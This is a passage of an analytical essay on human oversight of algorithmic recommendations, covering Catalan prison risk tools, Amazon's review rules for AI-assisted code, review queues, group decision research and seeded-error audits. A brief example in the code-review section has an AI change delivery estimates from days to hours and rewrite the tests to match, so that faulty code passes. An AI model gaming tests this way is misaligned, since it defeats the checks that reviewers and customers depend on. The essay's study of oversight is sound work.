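In *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, Desmarais describes a separate audit by Eticas, a company that examines algorithms. Eticas interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed public data on 3,600 people who left prison in 2015. It concluded that RisCanvi was unreliable, that many of the staff who used it did not trust it, and that it had failed to standardise decisions or reduce discretion.

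Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped create RisCanvi, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015. He said it reduces errors in decisions about release and makes it easier for professionals to work together.

The complaint about discretion is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff accept the score by default. If staff have a lot of discretion but rarely change the risk level, they are probably using that discretion when they answer the questions. Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon Clavell, said that nobody measures how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions. This is a fair criticism and also a reason not to assume that staff defer to the algorithm.

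Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who worked on the experiment with Portela, takes a more favourable view of the tool. He writes that it is about as accurate as human experts, that prison officials think well of it, and that it tends to be more lenient than they are. If he is right about leniency, a board that always followed the score would support release more often than one that used its own judgement. The board's scrutiny could then keep more people in prison, including some who would not have reoffended.

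But Castillo also calls RisCanvi the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition, and says it does not meet the AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems. Martínez Garay's team doubts that the Act's definition of AI covers the tool.

In one set of releases, between a third and about half of the people rated low risk for violent reoffending had received parole, compared with 1% to 3% of those rated high risk. A high rating seems to nearly rule out parole, but there is no comparison group to show whether a board that read the same files without a score would also have refused most of these people.

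### Prisoners without a valid score

A count of changed ratings does not cover prisoners without a recent assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) describes research by Andrés Pueyo and David Férez-Mangas on incidents in Catalan prisons from 2017 to 2022, including assaults and self-harm. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved, 5,785 (79%) had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not done one or because its six-month validity had expired.

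The Justice Department explained that some of these prisoners had only just arrived or were awaiting trial. Others may have had only the short assessment, which the study did not count. This reasonably explains part of the gap, but staff still had no current full score to accept or reject. *La Vanguardia* reported that 96.6% of prisoners had been through RisCanvi at least once, a figure that looks much more reassuring because it includes expired assessments.

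The two researchers also found that many prisoners with a low rating had committed violent acts, and they proposed changes to the risk factors. In February 2025 the department was recalibrating the algorithm and hoped to start using the new version that year. It is unclear whether it did so. Dribia had recommended replacing the model instead. It estimated that a machine-learning version could increase the share of reoffenders given a high rating by 10 to 20 percentage points, without more false alarms.

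### The Table of Risk Variables

The older tool is a formula meant to predict which prisoners will fail to return from temporary release. The Justice Ministry commissioned it in 1993, after a group that included a man who had absconded from temporary release murdered three girls in Alcàsser. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* found that prisons still use the formula unchanged.

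Prison staff score ten factors, including nationality, drug dependence, previous leave and the distance from the prison to the place of release. A computer program turns the scores into a percentage. The prison service treats 20% to 35% as normal and 40% or more as high. Miguel Clemente, the psychologist who led the work, thinks the scale should be centred on 50% and says the service chose a stricter one to avoid trouble.

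The formula gives the maximum risk to anyone from outside the EU who has no ties to Spain, even if every other factor is favourable. Yet only 83 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the sample behind it were in that group. The formula's predictions are right between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the risk level.

A technical team of psychologists, social workers, educators and others studies each application for leave with the treatment board, which recommends granting or refusing it. If the board's recommendation contradicts the risk table, the board must give special reasons in its report to the court. Disagreeing with the table therefore takes more work than agreeing with it. In a study of people checking emissions figures, participants let more errors through when rejecting a figure took extra work.

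Boards sometimes disagree with the table. María Yela, a prison psychologist since 1982, told Civio that boards turn down some prisoners with good scores and support others with bad ones. Nobody knows how often, because the Interior Ministry said it could not extract statistics on the table's use.

Ana Gordaliza, a social educator who speaks at board meetings but has no vote, said boards often use the table to give "a slightly scientific whitewash" to a decision they have already made. If the board thinks a foreign prisoner is ready for leave, its report doesn't mention the table and instead stresses, for example, that he has somewhere to stay and no drug problem. If this is common, the reports greatly overstate how often boards agree with the table, and some boards are avoiding their duty to explain why they disagree.

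Boards have less room to adjust the answers here than in RisCanvi, because nationality and distance are recorded facts. A board that disagrees with the score must therefore either say so or not mention it.

### When the judge also sees the score

A judge has the final say on leave, and prisoners can appeal to a provincial court. Civio read 250 provincial court rulings from 2024 that mentioned the table. In 206 of them, the court relied on its result, and 169 refused leave because the score was high or worse. In 37, the court used the table to overrule the treatment board. Some courts refused leave to prisoners whom the board had supported and whose score was "normal", because they considered a normal risk unacceptable.

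These numbers don't show how often courts follow the table in general, because Civio searched only for rulings that mentioned it. Judges may also cite it to support a decision they have reached for other reasons, as Gordaliza says boards do. But the 37 rulings show that a judge who sees the same score later and has not worked with the prisoner can overturn a board's decision to depart from it, even if the board was correcting an error.

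Courts can correct boards too. Borja, a former Valdemoro inmate, told Civio he had won most of his temporary releases on appeal. In one case, the Madrid court granted leave despite a negative report from the board and a bad risk score, because he had served enough of his sentence, had no record of misconduct and took part in prison activities.

RisCanvi seems to carry less weight on appeal. Martínez Garay's team found that provincial courts rarely let a high rating decide a case by itself. But lawyers told the team that the judges who rule first give high ratings a lot of weight, and prosecutors routinely appeal when a prisoner with a medium or high rating gets leave or parole.

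A score can also lead a court to count the same reason twice. Daniel Amelang, a lawyer, told Civio that courts refuse leave because a prisoner is foreign and because the table rates him as high risk, even though the rating is high because he is foreign. It is hard for prisoners to object because, until they appeal to the provincial court, they see only a number from the table and their lawyers have not seen the board's report.

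## Senior approval of AI-assisted code

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious outages in a week. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes what the Financial Times found in internal documents. According to the documents, a briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on such changes. Amazon denied introducing any such requirement.

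When an AI system writes code, the code is the recommendation, and approving it usually puts it into use. Software teams have required such approval for years, but AI has greatly increased the number of changes that need it.

### What Amazon denied and what it did

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting on 10 March. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted that line before the meeting. Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review.

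In a public statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, later reported a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to record each change in a documentation and approval tool, use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules, and get two people to review their work. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reported both the reset and Amazon's statement that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off on every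 AI-assisted change.

These accounts are compatible because Amazon denied making a rule for people who use AI, and the reset applied to important systems regardless of how engineers wrote the code. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Amazon temporarily required extra approvals, but not the first reports' claim that it required senior sign-off generally.

AI's role in the outages is disputed. According to NDTV, Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger an outage on 2 March that lost 120,000 orders. Amazon says the one incident involving AI tools had a cause unrelated to AI, and that its systems let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

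A larger outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million orders. According to the internal documents, the cause was a change that went live without formal documentation and approval. A second approver can't catch an error in a change that skips approval, so software that blocked unapproved changes would probably have helped more than requiring a second approval. In the wiki case, a senior engineer might have known that the page was out of date, but a reviewer who checked the advice against the same page would have thought it was correct.

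### What a second approver can learn

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a page where they show the lines they want to add and delete and give their reasons. The page also shows who wrote the change and whether it passed the automated tests. Colleagues can comment, ask for corrections or approve, and many teams block the change until somebody approves it.

Those tests run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they catch mistakes that somebody thought to test for. For example, an AI might change a shop's delivery estimates from days to hours and update the tests to match. Every test would pass, but the checkout page would still treat the number as days, so a customer due a parcel in two days would see an estimate of 48 days.

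The problem isn't visible in the changed lines, so a second approver who reads only those lines will probably miss it too. Someone who knows the checkout page, or who runs the whole shop software and places an order, could find it. This is the best argument for choosing a senior engineer as the second approver, though seniority helps only if the engineer knows the affected system.

Reviewers seem to know that tests are not enough. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about changes written by people and by AI. Of these, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. But reviewers' actual behavior is better evidence than these survey answers,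 because the airline pilots in the engine-fire simulation also described a careful standard that they had not followed during the flight.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Experiments can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, because the researchers know which code is wrong. Nobody has a full list of the errors in real projects, so their records can't be used this way. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Telling them that an AI, rather than a person, had written the revision made no detectable difference.

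Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained deliberate bugs. The researchers randomly labeled each piece as written by a very junior or very senior author, with or without AI. The AI label had no detectable effect. Engineers rated the same code as slightly worse, less readable and less secure when it was labeled as a junior author's work.

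The engineers had a lower opinion of the supposedly junior code but left no more comments on it than on the supposedly senior code, so they did not visibly check it more closely. Some left no comments even on code with bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Because the researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, the share of bugs that reviewers caught is unknown. The results do suggest a weakness in requiring extra approval only for junior engineers' work. Reviewers already think better of senior engineers' code, and under this rule one fewer person would read it.

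### Approvals without comment

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and people had visibly taken part in 16%.

However, the same researchers found that in projects that received both kinds of change, people visibly took part in 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. Instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, made up 26% of human comments on AI-written changes and under 2% on human-written ones. The records don't show anyone who read a change and approved it without comment.

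Whether a change gets reviewed may depend more on how many changes are submitted than on who or what wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, changes with traceable AI use were typically less likely to be reviewed, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave equal weight to each contributor instead of each change. Review rates fell below 30% for accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes.

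*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its engineers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

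AI-written changes at the company also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, the step that adds a change to the main code. Reviewing AI-written code seems to involve more conversation. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviews of it took 11.8% more rounds of exchange than human reviews of human-written code, partly because AI agents kept replying.

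A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports more worrying evidence from 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The typical code change did not get smaller, and approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell.

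The paper suggests that reviewers were increasingly approving changes out of habit. They may also have learned which tasks the agents did well and given the agents more of those, which would make a higher approval rate reasonable. The steady size of the changes does not rule this out, because a change can be easier to get right without being shorter.

### How a second approval creates a queue

A simple model from queueing theory shows why a modest increase in reviewing work can cause a long delay. It treats the reviewers as one server that handles one change at a time, in order of arrival. Changes arrive at random around a steady average rate, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the pattern lasts long enough for the queue to settle, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

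1/(capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured in changes per day. Suppose a team can review 50 changes a day. With 40 arrivals a day, a change takes 1/(50 − 40), or 0.1 working day, including the review itself. With 48 arrivals it takes 1/(50 − 48), or 0.5. In an eight-hour day, that is a rise from 48 minutes to four hours, caused by 20% more changes.

The review itself takes about ten minutes on average in both cases, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Changes tend to arrive in bunches, and reviewers can clear the backlog only when they have spare time. They are free for 20% of the day when 40 changes arrive daily, but for only 4% when 48 arrive.

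If every change needs two reviews from the same team, its 50 reviews a day cover only 25 changes. With 40 changes arriving each day, the backlog grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days, 300 changes are waiting, which would take 12 days to clear even if no more arrived. The formula no longer applies, because the queue never settles. The team would have to double its capacity to 100 reviews a day to get back to an average of 0.1 day.

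Real reviewers work in parallel, have other duties and review urgent changes first, so the exact times will differ. But in any team, the delay rises steeply as the workload approaches the reviewers' capacity. If the workload exceeds that capacity, the backlog grows until people change how they work.

There is little good evidence on how much compulsory approval delays code changes. At the financial technology startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after approval became binding on every account. Merges also rose from 45 to 129 a week, and the company changed its testing and merging procedures in the same period, so the approval rule may explain only part of the added time.

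### Ways to shorten the queue

Reviewers can clear a backlog most easily by reading less carefully. If they spend half as long on each change, two reviews take no more labour than one did. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many errors a hurried review catches. If one careful reviewer catches 40% of errors, two hurried ones must each catch about 23% to match that, assuming they judge independently. If the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already approved the change, each has to catch more.

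Productivity targets can add to the hurry. A memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures that could do harm if teams treated them as targets. It also says these counts have so far correlated well with the results that matter, so managers may be reluctant to give them up.

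Authors can also combine several changes into one so that they wait for approval only once, but reviewers then have more to understand at once. The experiment with 385 participants found that people accept more wrong revisions when code is complex. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier interviews and similar research suggesting that changes are easier to review when authors split them into logical parts.

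The team can also route changes around human reviewers. The company with the output target eventually began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. At the startup, AI agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews. One engineer described checking the agents' findings before deciding whether to post a review. The paper's author did not record a similar human check for approvals from their own account. The software stored both as the same kind of approval, so an organisation that counts approvals could think two people had read a change when neither had.

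It is better to reduce reviewers' work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that practitioners were more willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope and came with a reason, evidence beyond passing tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterwards. Preparing this takes the author longer, but the author's time is not what holds up the queue.

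### Saving the second approval for changes that are hard to reverse

A team can also require a second approval for only some changes. If the second review comes from the same pool and joins the same queue, the model gives these times for a team with 40 changes a day and capacity for 50 reviews:

| Changes that need a second review | Reviews needed per day | Average time with one review | Average time with two reviews |
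|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.10 day | |
| 10% | 44 | 0.17 day | 0.33 day |
| 20% | 48 | 0.50 day | 1 day |
| 25% or more | 50 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When some changes need two reviews, all changes wait longer, even those that need only one. This team could comfortably give a second review to one change in ten, but not to one in four.

AI use is a poor criterion for choosing which changes need senior approval. Almost 98% of the Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment said they used AI to generate code at least occasionally. A rule covering all AI-assisted changes would soon cover nearly every change, and it would give engineers a reason not to mention using AI.

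Reversibility is a better test of whether a change needs a second approver. If a team can restore the old version of a web page in two minutes, a mistake that gets past one reviewer does little harm. A change that permanently deletes customer records, sends payments or publishes private data justifies the delay of a second approval, because restoring the old code will not undo the damage.

But the team has to consider whether it can reverse the consequences of a change as well as the code. Amazon's 5 March outage lasted about six hours, and restoring the website did not recover the lost orders. Amazon chose the systems for its reset by their effect on customers, so the reset would cover such a case even if engineers could easily restore the old code.

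When a team can undo a change, releasing it to a few customers first may protect better than having a second person review it. If a faulty change reached only 1% of customers and lost orders at the same rate for the same time, the loss would be about 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. A limited release also protects against errors that no reviewer could see in the changed lines, such as the delivery estimate in the wrong units, provided somebody monitors the results and can stop the release.

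Authors should not decide for themselves whether their changes need a second approval, because they may underestimate the risk and have a reason to avoid the wait. Software can identify many of the changes that need one by flagging any that affect payments, access permissions or data deletion. It will miss some dangerous changes in other code, so the first reviewer also needs to be able to ask for a second approval.

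## When groups catch errors that individuals miss

Few studies have given the same AI recommendations to groups and to people working alone, so most of the eight cases can't show whether a group catches more errors. The table compares the cases, with two rows for the experiments on when people see the AI's answer. "No comparison" marks cases where nobody measured what a single reviewer would have done.

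| Case | Reviewers | Independent judgements? | Evidence besides the AI's answer | Decision rule | Errors caught, against one reviewer | Good advice rejected, against one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Student pilot and co-pilot | No | Map and gauges that were always right | Pilot acts | No significant change | Not reported |
| Reoffending predictions | Two or three online workers | No | Eight facts about the defendant | All must agree | Fewer (32%, not 47%) | Less (24%, not 37%) |
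| Logic puzzles in Milan | Four students | At first, then they talked | The puzzle | Team agrees on an answer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tiebreakers who did not see the AI's answer (simulated) | Two people, with the AI as a third vote | Yes | The case itself | Majority | Fewer, by about 12 points | Less, by about 10 points |
| Mayfield fingerprint | Three FBI examiners and a court's expert | Only the first examiner's | The two prints | Examiner and verifier must agree | No comparison (all four were wrong) | No comparison |
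| EU identification rule | Two trained people | "Separately", which the law does not define | None required | Both must confirm | No comparison (not yet in force) | No comparison |
| Breast screening in London | Pairs of screening staff | No | Mammograms, including earlier ones | Pair decides | No comparison (pairs overruled 74% of false alarms) | No comparison (pairs overruled 21% of correct recalls) |
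| Spanish prisons | Validator, treatment board, judge | No | The prisoner's record and conduct | Each can depart from the score | No comparison | No comparison |
| Code approval | One or more colleagues | Usually not | The code, its tests and the running program | Each required approver must agree | No comparison | No comparison |

None of the four rows with a comparison shows a group reliably catching more of the AI's errors than one person. Results were better in two related experiments that kept each person's work separate instead of combining it into a joint answer. In one, pairs monitoring automation found more failures than one person when each partner expected feedback on their own performance. In the other, people judging film reviews followed fewer of an AI's mistakes after they saw the verdict of someone who had judged the review without the AI, though they also rejected more good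 advice.

### A private judgement before discussion

In *The Cost of Collaboration*, people estimated percentages, such as the share of households with pets, either alone or in pairs. They then saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own. Individuals gave the other estimate a weight of 32.3%, and pairs gave it 19.5%. If the pairs had given it as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

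Other psychologists objected that pairs should give advice less weight than individuals do. If everyone is equally competent, one person should give an adviser's opinion half the weight, but a pair already holds two opinions and should give it only a third. By that standard, pairs and individuals were about equally stubborn.

Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that two partners do not give independent opinions if they start talking before either has settled on a number. The pairs in their study had done this, and their errors were about 17% larger than those from averaging the estimates of two people who worked apart.

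A later series of experiments with 799 students gave each side some support. In two of the three experiments, some pairs wrote down separate estimates before they talked. On the original questions, the average error across the series was 16.2 percentage points for individuals, 15.3 for pairs who talked immediately and 14.2 for pairs who first judged alone. Yet both kinds of pair gave outside advice only about two-thirds as much weight as individuals did. Pairs seem to trust their joint estimate more because it combines two opinions, without noticing when those opinions are no longer independent.

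Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017), in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, attribute the harm of talking first to the narrower range of answers that partners then consider. Partners who have already made separate estimates can use the discussion to throw out very large errors.

This is good evidence that a private first judgement improves a group's own answer. It is weaker evidence about catching an AI's errors, because the advice came from people and the groups gave numbers rather than deciding whether to approve something. Judging first also did not make pairs more willing to accept advice. That could be a drawback when the AI is accurate, since people who have already answered often stick to their mistakes.

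### Different information or skills

A group can know more than any of its members, but its members have to share what they know. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone knows favour a poor option and the facts only one member knows favour the best one. In *Group deliberation*, Collins describes a study by Stasser and Titus in which groups chose the best candidate for student president 83% of the time when every member had all the facts. When the researchers split up the same facts to create a hidden profile, groups rarely chose that candidate.

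Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, added an AI to such a task. They asked 81 teams of students in Germany to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Each student memorised only part of this information, and most of the facts that everybody knew made the best candidate look weak.

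| Team | Chose the best candidate | Mentioned facts everyone knew | Mentioned facts only one member knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 58% | 39% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 68% | 82% | 79% |
| Two people and an AI with one member's share of the facts | 29% | 86% | 58% |

Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The fully informed AI helped a great deal, but nine of the 28 teams that had it still chose someone else.

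The case of the partly informed AI is closer to the problem that review groups face. The AI recommended a wrong candidate, although it and the two people together had enough information to show this. Of the 22 teams whose discussions the researchers could analyse, 13 rejected its recommendation. But only eight of all 28 teams picked the right candidate, and in each of these at least one person had favoured that candidate before the discussion. The other teams that rejected the AI's choice mostly picked another wrong candidate. A panel that can only approve or refuse might therefore look better on such a case than one that has to supply the right answer.

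The teams in the table's last row also questioned the AI more, trusted it less and spent longer on its unique facts than on their own. Zercher and colleagues suspect that people distrusted facts nobody else could confirm. This is sensible when an AI may invent things, but it also filters out the kind of fact that a hidden profile requires. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model. Nobody in it decided alone, so it can't show whether a team does better than one person.

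Getting group members to share more facts is apparently not enough to change their decision. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. With all the facts, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but every member's own briefing put the runner-up ahead. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, who encouraged everyone to contribute and kept track of pros and cons. The AI facilitator got more facts into the discussion, mostly by drawing out the quietest members. Neither kind of facilitator significantly changed the decisions.

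One reason may be that people argue for the option they already prefer. Collins cites research on more than 500 mock jury trials in which observers never saw a juror volunteer information against their preferred verdict. *Quality of group decisions by board members* describes a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of hidden-profile research, which found that groups tend to stay with whatever most members preferred at the start.

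An AI recommendation could easily become that starting preference. Everyone on the housing panel sees "refuse", but perhaps only one officer has opened the bank statement. If the office gives its officers different documents so that they make different mistakes, it creates a hidden profile. The officer with the bank statement must then persuade a majority or have the power to stop the case alone. Where possible, the office would do better to give every officer the whole file and choose officers with different skills, just as a software team benefits from a reviewer who knows the checkout page.

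### A correct answer that one member can demonstrate

People can recognise the solution to some problems once they see it, but other answers, such as forecasts, can't be checked at the time. Collins reports a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. Groups got the right answer 79% of the time when most members had started with it, and still got it 44% of the time when most had started with a wrong one.

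Majority voting would have been right on 62% of the questions, and discussion was right on 66%. Per 100 questions, discussion corrected about 17 wrong majorities and overturned about 13 right ones, a net gain of only about 4. A group that can't tell a proof from a confident argument might gain nothing from discussion.

Groups do not always adopt the correct answer, even when it can be shown to be correct. In a card game where people had to work out a hidden rule, groups found about as many correct rules as their second-best members would have found alone, and fewer than their best members would have.

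In a more practical test at Stanford University, 124 students working alone and 40 groups of three judged whether social media posts about health, science and civic matters were true. Groups recognised 89.5% of the false posts, against 82.1% for individuals. They wrongly rejected 29% of the true posts, against 30% for individuals, so they were better at telling true from false and not just more sceptical. Discussion did not produce this improvement in the groups judging defendants.

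The majority answer of three randomly chosen students who had worked alone was correct for 90.1% of the false posts. Discussion may therefore not explain the groups' success, although one student may have known a fact that settled the matter. The students were right more than half the time about both true and false posts, so a vote without discussion could improve on their individual answers, which it could not do for the people judging defendants.

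Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a demonstration, as the Spanish and FBI examiners did in the Mayfield fingerprint case. And when an AI correctly marks a cancer that people cannot see, no reviewer can demonstrate that the AI is right.

### A rule that fits the costlier error

The news experiment also shows how much the decision rule matters when the reviewers stay the same. The researchers published how often a majority of three students was right and how often all three were. Combined with the students' individual scores, those figures imply roughly what other rules would have done:

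| Who can reject a post | False posts rejected | True posts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 82% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 99% | 66% |
| A majority of three | 90% | 23% |
| Only all three together | 57% | 2% |
| Three who talk until they agree (observed) | 90% | 29% |

A majority vote of these students misses fewer errors and rejects fewer good items than a single student does. The other voting rules reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. Suppose these students reviewed 1,000 AI recommendations with the same skill and 50 were wrong. Letting any one student stop a recommendation, instead of requiring a majority, would catch four or five more errors but reject about 410 more good recommendations, or roughly 90 for each extra error caught. The figure for the invented housing officers was about eleven. The students' figure is higher because their majority vote already catches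 most errors, which leaves few for a stricter rule to catch, and because each student is quick to reject good items.

To choose a rule, an organisation therefore needs to know both how harmful each error is and how often its own reviewers make it. For example, however harmful a wrongful arrest is, the European identification rule makes sense only if the verifiers don't reject too many true matches.

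A rule that everyone must agree also needs to cover what happens when people don't. When the groups judging defendants disagreed, they seem to have fallen back on the tool's prediction. Students judging the news also had to agree, but they had no AI prediction to fall back on. An office that requires consensus could send unresolved cases to a person who has not seen the AI's answer, or treat them as rejections if approving an error is the bigger danger.

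### Authority to disagree without penalty

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals use their freedom to overrule an AI. They did the study for the European Commission and recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person worked alone and chose between the two job or loan applicants in each of 12 pairs.

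About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants were free to ignore the AI, but they followed the discriminatory one as often as the fair one.

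Neither AI influenced people strongly. Even when an applicant's grade was two steps higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed whom they chose. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI they favoured neither sex, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men.

The professionals had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. The discriminatory model was also the more accurate one in the researchers' tests. For lending, its accuracy was 91.7%, against 84.5% for the other model. The experiment therefore shows that permission to overrule an AI does little when people can earn more by following it, not that people failed to notice a wrong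 prediction.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that the same conflict exists at work. They said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing it. Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 professionals, but their answers are plausible. An employer that wants objections could at least write down when it expects them.

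The cases offer only indirect evidence about penalties for disagreeing. Spanish prison boards and some of the people checking emissions figures had to do extra work to disagree, but none of the studies varied whether a group member who objected risked a reprimand or a colleague's annoyance. The argument for protecting dissenters therefore rests mostly on common sense and research into conformity.

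### Why groups followed one AI and overruled another

Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but pairs in *The Cost of Collaboration* listened to advice less than individuals did. Pairs in London overruled an AI on most of the cancers that were found only later. The London result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because nobody asked single arbitrators to judge the same mammograms, and they might have overruled the AI just as often.

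The order of events is still the most likely explanation for the difference between the COMPAS and estimating-pair results, since only the pairs had their own answer to defend when the advice arrived. The Milan teams that talked first also held on to their answers more, but there were only about seven teams in all. The London pairs also looked at the images before seeing the AI's marks.

The type of answer may matter too. The tool's prediction is more useful as a tiebreaker when two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a man will reoffend, because they can't settle on an answer in between as they could with a percentage.

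Pairs were also more confident than individuals in the later experiments, but confidence explained only about a tenth of the difference in how much weight they gave advice, less than it first appeared to. Expertise can't explain the contrast between COMPAS and the estimating pairs either, since neither group consisted of experts. It could help explain the London result, where trained staff had their own idea of what a cancer looks like, while the online workers judging defendants had much less reason to trust their own judgment.

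Neither COMPAS nor the London AI gave reasons. But the London AI's box on a mammogram shows people where to look, and they can dismiss it if they see nothing there, whereas COMPAS's prediction about the next two years gives them nothing to inspect. In the pilot-selection experiment, teams accepted the fully informed AI's recommendation 79% of the time and the partly informed AI's 41%. The fully informed AI could list facts that team members recognised, which may have persuaded them. But it also had more information and recommended a different candidate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a checkable explanation.

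People may also check less when they see others accept an AI's answer without checking. Biswas (2026) simulated this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, and an index of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making people's checks visible to one another reversed the effect. The simulation assumed this tendency to copy and had no human participants, so it shows what the tendency could do but not whether people have it.

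No study has tested whether expertise, explanations or copying cause groups and individuals to respond differently to the same AI. An experiment could give both the same recommendations and vary only whether people commit to an answer before seeing them. If groups still followed the AI more than individuals did after committing, the timing of the recommendations could not fully explain the difference.

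## How to tell review from rubber-stamping

An organisation doesn't need a laboratory experiment to find out whether its own review group catches errors, but it can't rely on the override rate alone.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong, and two panels each override 200. The first panel reads the files, and the second rejects recommendations at random.

| | Panel that reads the files | Panel that rejects at random |
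|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught, of 500 | 180 (36%) | 10 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected, of 9,500 | 20 | 190 |
| Errors left among the 9,800 approved | 320 | 490 |

The random panel catches ten errors in the 200 recommendations it reviews because 5% of all recommendations are wrong, and a random sample has about the same error rate.

Changes in the override rate are also hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists whose hospitals had introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the first year the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year 12%. The researchers acknowledge that this decline could mean either that the radiologists had learned the flags were usually right or that they had stopped checking them.

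The rate also depends on what counts as an override. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, radiologists' reports differed from the AI's output in 84% of 650 scans, but that figure included any difference in the number, size or location of nodules. The reports differed on nodules that called for action in 52% of the scans.

### Seeded errors

The most direct test is to put deliberate errors into the queue, as an internal team proposed for the FBI's fingerprint checks, and count how many the group rejects. Security screening already does this. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught each one.

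If a panel catches 21 of 60 seeded errors, its estimated catch rate is 35%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 60)

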